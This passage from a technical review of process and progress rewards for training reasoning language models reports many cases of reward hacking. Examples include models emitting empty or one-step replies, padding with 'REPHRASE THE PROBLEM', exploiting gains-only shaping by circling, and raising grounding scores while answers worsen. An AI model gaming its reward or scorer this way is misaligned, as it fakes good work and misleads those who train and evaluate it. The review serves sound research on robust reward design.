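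*Logs of PURE*, the developers' training records, reports further runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With 80, 800 and 8,000 checked answers among 8,000 problems, average accuracy was 48.3%, 53.3% and 50.9%. The apparent peak at 800 may be chance, because the three averages lie between 44.1% and 46.0% without AMC23. With all 8,000 answers checked, training on summed scores was also stable and reached 51.2%, so using the minimum seems to matter most when few checked answers are available.

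### Hacking that the minimum did not prevent

Every run that used only step scores eventually led to reward hacking. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at iteration 270, when the step reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. By the end, the model usually gave empty or irrelevant replies, an outcome Cheng and colleagues call inevitable with a scorer that processes text from left to right.

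The minimum itself probably contributes, since each added step is another chance of a low score. If the scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, a three-step solution has a 14% chance of containing at least one such error, and a ten-step solution has a 40% chance. Using the minimum therefore removes the incentive to pad but also encourages the model to write fewer steps.

The one-step solutions came from an early version of the baseline, which subtracted the other rollouts' average per-step reward at every step. The software recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length, which is the same for every rollout.

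They used checked answers to prevent empty replies. With a tenth of the answers checked, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably for 500 iterations. But the protection depends on the balance between the answer reward and the step scores. A mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B with the step scores doubled collapsed within five iterations, after repetitive responses began to pass the answer check. Treating repetitive correct responses as wrong did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

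Two other methods limit the damage. Fan and colleagues give zero reward to any response from which a program cannot extract an answer. This rules out empty replies without requiring known answers. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reduces the weight on step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, because with a fixed weight the outcome reward began to fall after update 30.

### A 2026 rerun with different scorers

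In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reran PURE on the same three models using its published code, with T = 0.1 and three random seeds. They used two scorers of their own, both built on a 14-billion-parameter model. One was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and the other on the same solutions without the labels, using the probabilities that the 14-billion-parameter model assigned to marking each step right or wrong.

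With the human-labelled scorer, all three models hacked the reward, even when a tenth of the problems had checked answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so within 50 iterations, far earlier than in the original experiments. The models eventually wrote almost nothing, and the scorer rated these replies at about 0.65. In one run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, hacking began earlier with checked answers than without them. The rerun used twice the original learning rate when training on step scores alone, which may explain some of the difference from the original results.

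The scorer trained without labels was more resistant to reward hacking. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on its scores alone with no sign of hacking. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three benchmarks. The step-score results for Qwen2.5-7B come from the last checkpoint before hacking.

| Model | Correctness only | Step scores without human labels | The same, with 10% checked answers |
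| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 | 47.2 |

Step scores again did at least as well as correctness alone, but adding checked answers did not improve accuracy on any model. In the original experiments, adding them had raised accuracy by 2.0 to 4.0 points. Gadetsky and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight throughout, and suggest that a different weight or more checked answers might change the result.

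Qwen2.5-7B hacked the scorer trained without labels too, at about iteration 100. It wrote one correct opening sentence and stopped. When asked for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it only set out the two cases and scored 0.99. When a response has a single step, the minimum score is that step's score, so the model had nothing to gain by finishing.

To find out why the two scorers failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third with ordinary supervised learning on labels from the second. With this scorer, the model stopped giving empty replies and instead wrote complete solutions as one long step. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on how the scorer is trained. PURE removes most of the reward for padding, and Pan and colleagues write that it "solves" the bias that summed scores create, but the stability of training still depends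 on the scorer.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, redesign the scorer so that they can sum its scores safely. It estimates h, the probability that a step makes the right answer unreachable, given that all the earlier steps were sound. The step's reward is log(1 − h). These rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is correct, which amounts to the product that Cheng and colleagues rejected, in a form that suits long solutions. No step's reward can exceed zero, so an extra step can lower the total but never raise it. Like the minimum, this reward therefore encourages the model to write fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of training on known answers, and less hacking than with other scorers.

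## Paying for progress toward a correct answer

A reward for progress scores each step by how much it changes the probability that the model will eventually answer correctly. A true but useless remark therefore receives no reward, whereas a score for correctness would give it credit.

Suppose a model that has only read the question has a 0.2 chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 0.5 after its first step, 0.4 after the second, and 0.9 after the third. The steps' progress is +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, which sums to 0.7, the difference between the final and initial chances. If the model then repeats its third step in other words, the chance stays at 0.9, so the repetition earns no reward for progress.

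Researchers estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer by sampling completions, like those Gao and colleagues used to label steps, but take the share that reach the known answer. These estimates are noisy: with 20 completions and a true chance of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 for one estimate and 0.16 for the difference between two, so a step that raises the chance by 0.1 is hard to tell from one that adds nothing.

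In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's chance of success changed over the course of its solutions to AIME 2024 problems. They estimated the chance at each point from 128 completions, which cuts the error of a difference between two points to about 0.06. They kept only solutions that ended in the right answer and left out problems that a model always solved. Across six models, the chance rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of these solutions. In 5% to 41%, it dropped sharply at some point, often because the model had pursued an approach that didn't work. Unlike an outcome reward, a progress reward would penalize those steps.

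Rewarding progress can also give credit to the wrong steps. A long multiplication that the model always gets right earns nothing, even if the solution needs it, while a lucky guess can earn almost all of the reward. In 20% of the correct solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chance of a correct answer stayed near zero until a late jump, a pattern that Bachmann and colleagues link almost entirely to guessing. Qwen3-32B never showed this pattern.

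### Potential-based shaping

Paying for differences is an old idea in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide a learner toward its goal. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

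The factor γ discounts later rewards and equals 1 in everything below. For a language model, a state is the question plus the text so far, and progress is the case where Φ is the chance of success. (The Delta method also pays differences, but with the opposite sign.)

Over a response with T steps the terms telescope, because every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

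(Φ_1 − Φ_0) + (Φ_2 − Φ_1) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ_0

Φ_0 depends only on the question. If Φ_T is also the same for every finished response, the model cannot change the total bonus, so the best policy is the same with or without it. This is why the theorem sets the final potential to zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

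A chance of success does not end at zero, since a finished response is either right or wrong. If Φ_T equals correctness, c, the progress terms add up to c − Φ_0, and with weight w on progress the reward is

R = c + w(c − Φ_0) = (1 + w)c − wΦ_0

Correct answers still receive a higher total reward than wrong ones at any weight. But GRPO's normalization cancels the constant and the factor 1 + w, so assigning the exact total at the end of a response gives the same advantages as the plain outcome reward. Rewarding progress can change a GRPO update only if steps receive separate credit or the estimates are wrong.

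The result is different when the potential is a trained score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies shaping under GRPO, using a learned score of the thinking as the potential Φ and scoring the question alone as zero. The shaping terms for a response therefore add up to the score of the finished response. That total is an ordinary reasoning score, so whether a wrong answer can outrank a right one again depends on the score's weight or on a gate.

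### What happens if only gains count

The guarantee also depends on penalizing steps that lower the chance of a correct answer. If the reward counts only increases, a model can write a step that raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, cast doubt on the step so that the chance falls back to 0.4, and then restore the step. Each cycle adds 0.1 to the reward, so ten cycles add as much as a correct answer. If the reward also subtracts decreases, the gain and loss in each cycle cancel out.

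Klassen (2016), presenting the 1999 paper to a university class, illustrates this with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a shaping bonus adds 3 for every move toward the goal. Moving forward and then back earns a net reward of 1, so an agent that rides back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

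Noise has a similar effect even if the model never goes in circles. If the true chance of a correct answer is 0.5 and each estimate of it uses 20 completions, a step that makes no progress is as likely to get a positive progress estimate as a negative one. When negative estimates are ignored, such a step receives an average reward of about 0.06, so sixteen of them would earn about as much as a correct answer.

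### Why a second model measures the progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give each step its own credit and measure progress with a prover, a separate policy that finishes the solution from each point. If P is the trained model's chance of success and M is the prover's, the credit for a step is

P(after) + w[M(after) − M(before)]

If the trained model is its own prover, this becomes (1 + w)P(after) − wP(before). P(before) is the same whichever step the model writes next, so it cannot favour one candidate over another. The update is therefore the one that the outcome reward alone would give, scaled up by 1 + w. On hard problems, a weak model's own progress is also close to zero at nearly every step, because the model rarely succeeds from any point in a solution. VinePPO, published at about the same time, does use the model's own progress, estimated from fresh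 completions. Setlur and colleagues argue that its gains are much smaller than those from a well-chosen prover.

A very strong prover is no better, because it can solve the problem from almost any point, even after a useless step, so M hardly changes. In an idealised setting with exact probabilities, Setlur and colleagues prove that the improvement from a small update grows with the variance of the prover's progress across the steps the model might write, and shrinks if the steps that help the prover differ greatly from those that help the model.

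One family of provers gives the model K attempts and counts a success if any of them is right, so M = 1 − (1 − P)^K. The table shows how much M differs between two candidate steps with such a prover.

| Model's chance after each step | Gap with K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A few extra attempts make the better step stand out on the hard problem in the first row, but hide the difference between the steps on the easier problem. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search through possible solutions from a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

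The shaping theorem does not cover this reward because each step receives only its own progress. If a step also received the progress of every later step, the sum would telescope to c − M(before), and an exact prover would have no influence on which step the model prefers. Crediting each step separately gives the prover that influence, but it can also lead the model to prefer a worse step. At w = 5, a step that lowers the model's chance of a correct answer by 0.2 and raises the prover's by 0.1 scores 0.3 higher than a step that changes neither.

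Setlur and colleagues trained 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma models on MATH, with solutions of at most 512 tokens. Sampling completions throughout training would have been slow, so they trained a 9-billion-parameter scorer to predict a partial solution's chance of success. The scorer's training data for each policy contained more than 300,000 partial solutions with 20 completions each, or about six million completions. They set the weight w to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, and most weights from 0.5 to 6 gave better results than the outcome reward alone.

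They report that earlier work had gained only 1% to 2% from using automatically trained step scorers in reinforcement learning. Their own runs ended with accuracy more than 7% higher than training on outcomes alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, although both trained models overtook it within a few updates. A prover can therefore be useful without being better at solving problems than the model it helps. These were strong results for 2024, but the solutions were short compared with the thousands of tokens that reasoning models now write.

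Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. Across several runs, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If the prover has a 0.6 chance of success before and after that line, the line gets a reward of 0.6, whereas a progress reward would give it zero. The rest of the solution got worse. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, the model rephrased the question and found the right formula but calculated the wrong number.

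### A potential that can only fall

Zhang and colleagues' scorer, Conditional Reward Modeling, also comes from potential-based shaping. Its potential is log S(t), where S(t) is the estimated probability that no step up to t has put the right answer out of reach. The reward for a step is the change in that potential, which equals log(1 − h), where h is the estimated probability that the step puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has. If S falls from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, h is 0.25 and the reward is −0.29.

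Unlike the chance of success, S can never rise, because the model of reasoning behind it treats a fatal error as permanent. The step that finds the key idea therefore earns at most zero, the same as a harmless repetition, so the score measures only the damage a step does.

Zhang and colleagues cite the shaping theorem to support their reward. Under that theorem, shaping doesn't change which policy is best for an original reward, but their runs without checked answers have no original reward. The model can still benefit from any error in the scorer's estimate of whether the finished solution is right.

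On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 48.5% with the scorer alone, 43.7% with checked answers alone and 49.7% with both. AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, strongly affects these averages. Without it, they are 49.6%, 46.4% and 52.9%. The scorer still leads checked answers by about three points, and using both still gives the highest accuracy.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with two other step scorers, a standard process reward model and one that learns to rank steps against each other. In both runs, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH fell. The responses grew long and a measure of repeated phrases came close to its maximum, neither of which happened with Conditional Reward Modeling.

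### Progress measured by forcing an answer

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, dispense with a trained scorer. Their method, MRT, is for models that think at length, trying an approach, doubting it and trying another. It divides the thinking into episodes, which typically begin with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". To measure an episode's progress, it interrupts the model, tells it that time is up and makes it answer from what it has written so far:

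progress of episode j = J(answer now, with episode j) − J(answer now, without it)

J is the share of forced answers that are correct. The training objective multiplies these terms by a weight and adds them to the outcome reward. The published lists of training settings do not include the weight.

The motivation came from an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. Qu and colleagues interrupted the model at successive points as it worked on 40 hard competition problems. In solutions with 41 to 45 episodes, further thinking often failed to raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Stopping the model earlier, making it answer several times, and taking the majority answer was more accurate than letting it continue.

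During reinforcement learning, MRT cuts a response at a random point and samples two sets of continuations, one that keeps thinking and one that answers at once. It compares the two sets to measure progress. If three of four immediate answers are right but only one of four longer continuations is, the group's mean is 0.5, and the advantages average +0.5 for answering at once and −0.5 for thinking on. If the counts are reversed, the update favours more thinking. MRT therefore discourages longer responses only when the extra thinking does not help.

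The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks for two models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome and progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe this as two to three times the gain from outcome rewards, but the difference is only about one point. Both models had already had extensive training, so neither method had much room to improve them. The token savings are more striking. After training with progress rewards, the second model needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy than after outcome-only training. On AIME 2024, it needed about five times fewer than before this training. A plain length penalty cut the first model's average accuracy to 50.8%.

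This takes extra computation because each update needs an additional set of forced answers, and a variant that fine-tunes on selected solutions samples 20 completions at every point. Qu and colleagues left their 7-billion-parameter model out of the reinforcement learning runs because of the computation required. They expect MRT to perform better even with equal total computation but did not test this, so an outcome-only run with more samples might close some of the one-point gap.

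MRT's reward uses no trained step scorer that a model could exploit, because a program checks every forced answer against the known one. *SHAPE* (2026), a later method that also uses potentials, calls the reward "not hackable", in contrast to such scorers. But a model that guesses well can still earn rewards for progress without reasoning, and the reward protects against going in circles only while it counts losses as well as gains.

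Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *REChart*, adapt MRT and drop the losses. Their 8-billion-parameter model looks at a chart, reads an editing instruction and writes code for the new chart. Since charts are not simply right or wrong, the main reward is a fidelity score that averages the similarity of the code, the structure and the appearance. The training software gives each rollout a random thinking budget, cuts the thinking off if it exceeds the budget, and produces a chart with and without the last segment of thinking. The second term is

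R_eff = max(fidelity with the last segment − fidelity without it, 0)

and both terms have a weight of 0.5. Because the bonus covers only one segment, the model cannot collect it repeatedly by going back and forth. It could, however, gain by saving its useful thinking for the end. A chart that scores 0.8, up from 0.7 without the last segment, earns 0.45. A worse chart that scores 0.7, up from 0.1, earns 0.65. The random budget makes this risky for the model, since the cut may come before the useful part.

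Chart quality barely changed compared with GRPO on fidelity alone. Overall scores on three tests moved by between −0.6 and +0.1 points, while the model used 26% to 37% fewer thinking tokens. Part of that reduction came from the random budgets. Compared with a run that had the budgets but not the progress term, the model used 14% to 34% fewer thinking tokens.

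## Paying for good reasoning only when the answer is right

Most rewards for steps or progress also give credit for reasoning that leads to wrong answers, so a model can gain by writing text that a scorer rates highly without solving the problem. A gate prevents this by making the reasoning reward depend on correctness. A hard gate multiplies the reasoning score by correctness, as in the gated form. A soft gate lets a wrong answer keep part of its reasoning reward. A smooth gate increases the reasoning reward gradually as the answer improves, which suits answers that can be partly right.

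### A hard gate on judged reasoning

*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) puts a hard gate on a reward for solving mathematics exam problems. Each of the 151 problems introduces an unfamiliar concept and has three questions about it. The model has to answer the third, usually a proof. In training, the prompt can include solutions to the first two questions as hints, but at test time it contains none.

A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares each response with a human-written solution. It decides whether the response is correct and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. With p for that rating, the reward is

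R = 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4) if the response is correct, and R = 0 if it is not

A correct response therefore earns 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for a rating of 1, 2 or 3, and 1.0 for a rating of 4 or 5. Tu and colleagues chose a hard gate because the third question usually states the claim the model has to prove. A model can copy that claim as its conclusion and precede it with plausible-sounding but invalid steps.

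They compared gates by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 of the problems, with human-written hints, and testing it on the other 46. The third column converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

| Gate | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved | Wrong responses rated 3 or higher (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.13 | 18 | 34.2 |
| Soft | 41.30 | 19 | 18.7 |
| Hard | 45.65 | 21 | 0.0 |

The model trained with the hard gate solves two or three more problems than the ungated model. Even if it solved every problem the ungated model solved plus three more, a paired test would give p = 0.25, which is far from significant.

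Individual training runs also vary by about this much. With the hard gate, three runs solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Tu and colleagues don't list separate runs for the other two gates, but three runs of the same model trained without hints solved 11, 15 and 16, so a single run can fall three problems short of the average. Even this spread may be unreliable, because in eight of the ten conditions they list, one run is exactly three problems below the mean, another is one above and the third is two above. Independent runs would hardly ever repeat this pattern so often. The results also depend on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 regraded 46 responses from each of three training conditions and accepted two or three fewer per condition than o3-mini did.

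Tu and colleagues sampled only two rollouts per problem, which limits what the comparison can test. If the two rewards differ, standard GRPO gives the higher one an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however far apart they are. Without a gate, a right answer still earns at least 0.7, and a wrong one earns at most 0.3 because the judge is not allowed to rate a wrong response above 3. So when one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one gets the higher reward with or without the gate. The gate doesn't affect pairs of right answers either. The hard gate and no gate differ only when both answers are wrong, so the experiment tests whether a model should learn from a judge's preference between two wrong answers.

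The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the noise. With pairs, changing the base reward from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 cannot alter any advantage, since the order of the two rewards stays the same. Yet Tu and colleagues report average accuracies over three runs of 42.75%, 45.65% and 42.03% for base rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Accuracy thus differed by up to 3.6 points across settings that do not affect training, which is more than 80% of the size of the 4.35-point gap between the soft and hard gates.

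The 0.0% in the last column, which Tu and colleagues present as the disappearance of reward hacking, probably counts ratings after the gate has removed those of wrong responses. The gate changes the reward but not the judge's rating, so a wrong response could still be rated 3 or higher. If none were, the average rating over all test responses could not exceed 3.37, even with every correct response rated 5. The reported average is 3.89. If the 0.0% was counted after the gate, it follows from the gate's definition, and the model may still write convincing wrong proofs.

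The hints made a larger difference than the gate. Accuracy was 30.4% without hints, 39.1% with hints written by o3-mini and 45.7% with human-written ones. On three other models, with the same reward and gate, hints taken from the wrong problem gave about the same accuracy as no hints. The comparisons do not include a run with useful hints and a plain outcome reward, so the effect of the reasoning term is unknown.

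### Matching steps to a reference

*StructReward* also has a hard gate, but a program scores the steps. It compares the result of each step with the results in a reference solution to the same problem. The reward is

R = 0.10f + 0.25c + 0.75cm(1 + 0.15k)

Here c is correctness, and m is the share of the model's steps that match the reference. The term f is 1 if the format is valid and 0 otherwise, and k is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer can earn only the 0.10 for format.

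Since m is a share of the steps the model wrote, padding lowers it, but leaving steps out carries no penalty. A one-step response that states the right answer can match the last step of the reference and receive the maximum reward of 1.21. A sound solution that takes a different route may match few steps and receive much less.

Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 3.6 to 4.4 points over the starting models, which had 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But the full method also trains on worked solutions and error-spotting exercises, and no ablation removes the gate or the step reward. Each result comes from one run.

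Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right also depends on how correctness is checked. Gwak and Ritter make reasoning eligible for reward when its answer is the most common among the rollouts, provided at least two agree, so reasoning that reaches a popular wrong answer is eligible too. For code, running the program is a more reliable check. A survey by Liu and colleagues lists Posterior-GRPO, which rewards reasoning only if the code passes.

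*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse condition, in which a correct answer is rewarded only if the entire reasoning process passes a check. This avoids rewarding lucky guesses but, as with PURE's minimum, a sound solution can lose its whole reward if one step is wrongly rejected.

### A search agent that scored higher as its answers got worse

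Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (subtitled *What Broke & Why*), turned to a gate after an additive reward failed. The model had 4 billion parameters and answered factual questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. Its reward for correctness was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the known answer. The full reward had five terms:

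R = F1 + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions

Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the passages the model retrieved. The penalties are for the number of searches, near-duplicate searches and malformed commands.

At step 500 of training, the model's answers exactly matched the known answer on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. A wrong answer can easily be well grounded. If a passage names both the director and the producer of a film, a model that gives the producer as the director still earns full marks for grounding.

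The responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was not the cause. The video-editing agents in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* may have run out of turns for a similar reason, since their step scores favoured inspecting the video, reasoning and reflecting.

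The size of the fall in Verma's run is uncertain. Two later evaluations of the agent's best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average exact match of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found the reason for the difference. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall, although the two scores that show the fall come from the same run.

### A smooth gate and its temperature

Verma replaced the sum with

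R = F1 + g · (w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions), where g = F1 · sigmoid(F1)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from very negative to very positive. The second column of the table shows Verma's gate. The last two columns show an illustrative gate that is not from Verma, sigmoid((F1 − 0.5)/T), where T is a temperature.

| F1 | Verma's gate | Illustration, T = 1 | Illustration, T = 0.1 |
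| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.378 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.401 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.450 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.550 | 0.881 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.993 |

The sigmoid in Verma's gate rises only from 0.50 to 0.73 over the whole range of F1, so nearly all the gating comes from multiplying by F1. If answers could only be right or wrong, the gate would be either 0 or 0.731, which is the same as a hard gate with a smaller weight. A smooth gate therefore makes a difference only when answers can earn partial credit.

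In the illustration, a high temperature T weakens the gate. At T = 1, a completely wrong answer keeps 38% of its reasoning reward and a perfect one keeps 62%, so the gate barely separates them. Suppose the reward is F1 plus w times the gate times a reasoning score between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a completely wrong answer with perfect reasoning scores higher than a perfect answer with a reasoning score of 0 once w exceeds about 2.6. At T = 0.1, this happens only once w exceeds about 149. Lowering T further turns the gate into a hard threshold at F1 = 0.5, so answers below that point get no reward for their reasoning.

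A jump in the reward causes no difficulty for policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, because they never differentiate the reward. Verma argues otherwise, claiming that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable while the jump in a hard gate makes updates unstable. The GRPO gradient, which *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) writes out, multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the advantage, which is a fixed number by then. The ordinary outcome reward also jumps from 0 to 1.

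The better argument for a smooth gate is that it gives partly correct answers some credit for good reasoning. Suppose two answers both have an F1 of 0.4, but only one is grounded in what the model found. With a hard threshold at 0.5, both earn the same reward. Verma's gate is 0.24 at an F1 of 0.4, so the grounded answer earns slightly more, and the model can learn to use its sources before it gets answers fully right. A smooth gate also reduces the effect of small scoring accidents, such as a middle name in the reference answer, that could push an answer across a hard threshold.

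### What the gate does to penalties

Verma's gate multiplies the penalties as well as the grounding reward. Suppose a response gets no grounding reward and loses 0.6 for needless searches. If its answer is wrong, it scores −0.6 under the plain sum, compared with 0 for a wrong answer without those searches. Under the gate, both score 0. The gated reward therefore does almost nothing to discourage needless searches on questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

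Penalties still apply to right answers, so with these searches a right answer receives 0.56 instead of 1. If the penalties exceeded the grounding reward by more than 1.37, it would receive less than a wrong answer. A designer could gate only the grounding reward and apply the penalties to every answer, which would discourage further searching even on questions the model gets wrong. But the penalties would then apply in full to right answers. A right answer with no grounding reward and penalties above 1 would receive less than a wrong answer with no penalties, so the designer would also have to keep the total penalty below 1.

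Verma also points out that if F1 is close to zero on nearly every rollout, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing from the extra terms. Verma suggests first training such a model on worked examples, giving more partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

### How much Verma's ablations support the gate

Verma reports which ablations finished and how strongly each supports a conclusion. Clip-Cov, in the fourth row, is a technique for keeping a model's outputs varied during training.

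| Change to the gated reward | Status | Outcome | Verma's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 only | Stopped near step 600 | Collapsed, with many needless searches | Strong |
| Plain sum, no gate | Finished | Survived but did worse | Strong |
| Constant gate | Finished | Worst of these first four | Strong |
| No Clip-Cov | Finished | Unsteady, and worse on questions needing several searches | Strong |
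| No grounding term | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Grounding appears essential | Moderate |
| No cost term | Paused near step 250 | No conclusion | Weak |
| No redundancy term | Not started | None | Pending |

The ablation tables contain no accuracy figures, so the size of the gate's benefit is unknown. The results also seem to conflict with Verma's view that changing the weights only moves the hack elsewhere. If a constant gate multiplies the extra terms by the same number whatever the F1, the reward is a plain sum with different weights. The two ungated ablations would then differ only in their weights, yet one did clearly worse than the other. The ungated ablation also did not collapse, whereas the original ungated run collapsed twice, so something other than the gate must have helped.

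The finished agent was not clearly better than earlier agents. At its best checkpoints, it averaged 28.2% exact match on six benchmarks, compared with 33.9% for Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters. It scored higher than Search-R1 on two of the six.

### Scoring the reasoning only when every answer is wrong

A hard gate gives no update when every answer in a group is wrong, which happens often on difficult problems. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every rollout wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. Their gate works the opposite way to H2R's. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the update uses correctness alone. If every answer is wrong, it uses scores from a process reward model. If every answer is right, there is no update.

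When every answer in a group is wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same response. It then standardizes these sums over all the steps in the group, so each step has its own advantage.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A model therefore gains nothing from a style that raises all the sums equally. But the proof does not cover extra steps. Suppose one failed solution has three steps, another has six, and every step scores 0.5. The first step gets an advantage of +1.84 in the longer solution and 0 in the shorter one, while the last step of each gets −1.22. The update favours long solutions and discourages ending them, a weakness Gao and colleagues also found in summed step scores. VeriGate limits this effect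 by using the sums only in groups where every answer is wrong.

The table gives average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, calculated from its results on six benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Correctness only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, in every group | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 |
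| VeriGate's step advantages, in every group | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, which is the average of the percentage gains on each benchmark. In points, the gain is 3.0, or 1.1 without AMC, a benchmark of competition problems. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it is 1.6 points. The runs that used step scores in every group had no correctness reward, and their results confirm that correctness is needed. In a separate ablation, Agrawal and colleagues added a weighted correctness reward to the step scores on every problem, without a gate. They prefer VeriGate partly because this sum requires choosing an extra weight.

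Agrawal and colleagues also checked for hacking with a second scorer that they had not used in training. The model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the training scorer but only 0.03 from the second. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its scores depended much less on which scorer was used. Both models answered fewer than 2% of these questions correctly, so the better-rated reasoning had not led to more correct answers.

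The evidence on learning from failed attempts is mixed. Tu and colleagues' ungated model, which learned from a judge's ratings of failures, did slightly worse than their gated one. But VeriGate improved slightly with step scores, and Wu and colleagues' software agents improved with comparisons of failed patches. Those comparisons used a reference solution, which probably made them more reliable.

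### A report that nothing worked

Liu, Dhole and colleagues report in an appendix that they tried many process rewards and found none effective. They trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on artificial deduction problems. In some, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, and in others it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. Half of the problems had no valid derivation, which the model was supposed to recognise.

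They divided the reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. In some runs the reasoning and the answer received separate rewards, and in others the text before the answer received a weighted combination of the two. The step scores came from a language model judge, from rules that compared intermediate values, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful learning signal on either type of problem, and a plausible reward for one type did not suit the other.

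The appendix contains no accuracy figures or weights and does not mention a gate, so it provides little evidence about any one design. It is still useful for balancing papers that each present a single successful design. The price problems should have suited process rewards, since a program can check every intermediate value.

Their own solution, ANCHOR, adds a known correct solution to each group of five rollouts. If all five are wrong, a 0-or-1 reward gives the added solution an advantage of +2.24 and each wrong rollout −0.45. The model can learn from the group without any score for its reasoning, but every training problem needs a known correct solution. The hints in H2R serve a similar purpose by making right answers more likely on hard problems.

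### Using step scores to choose rollouts

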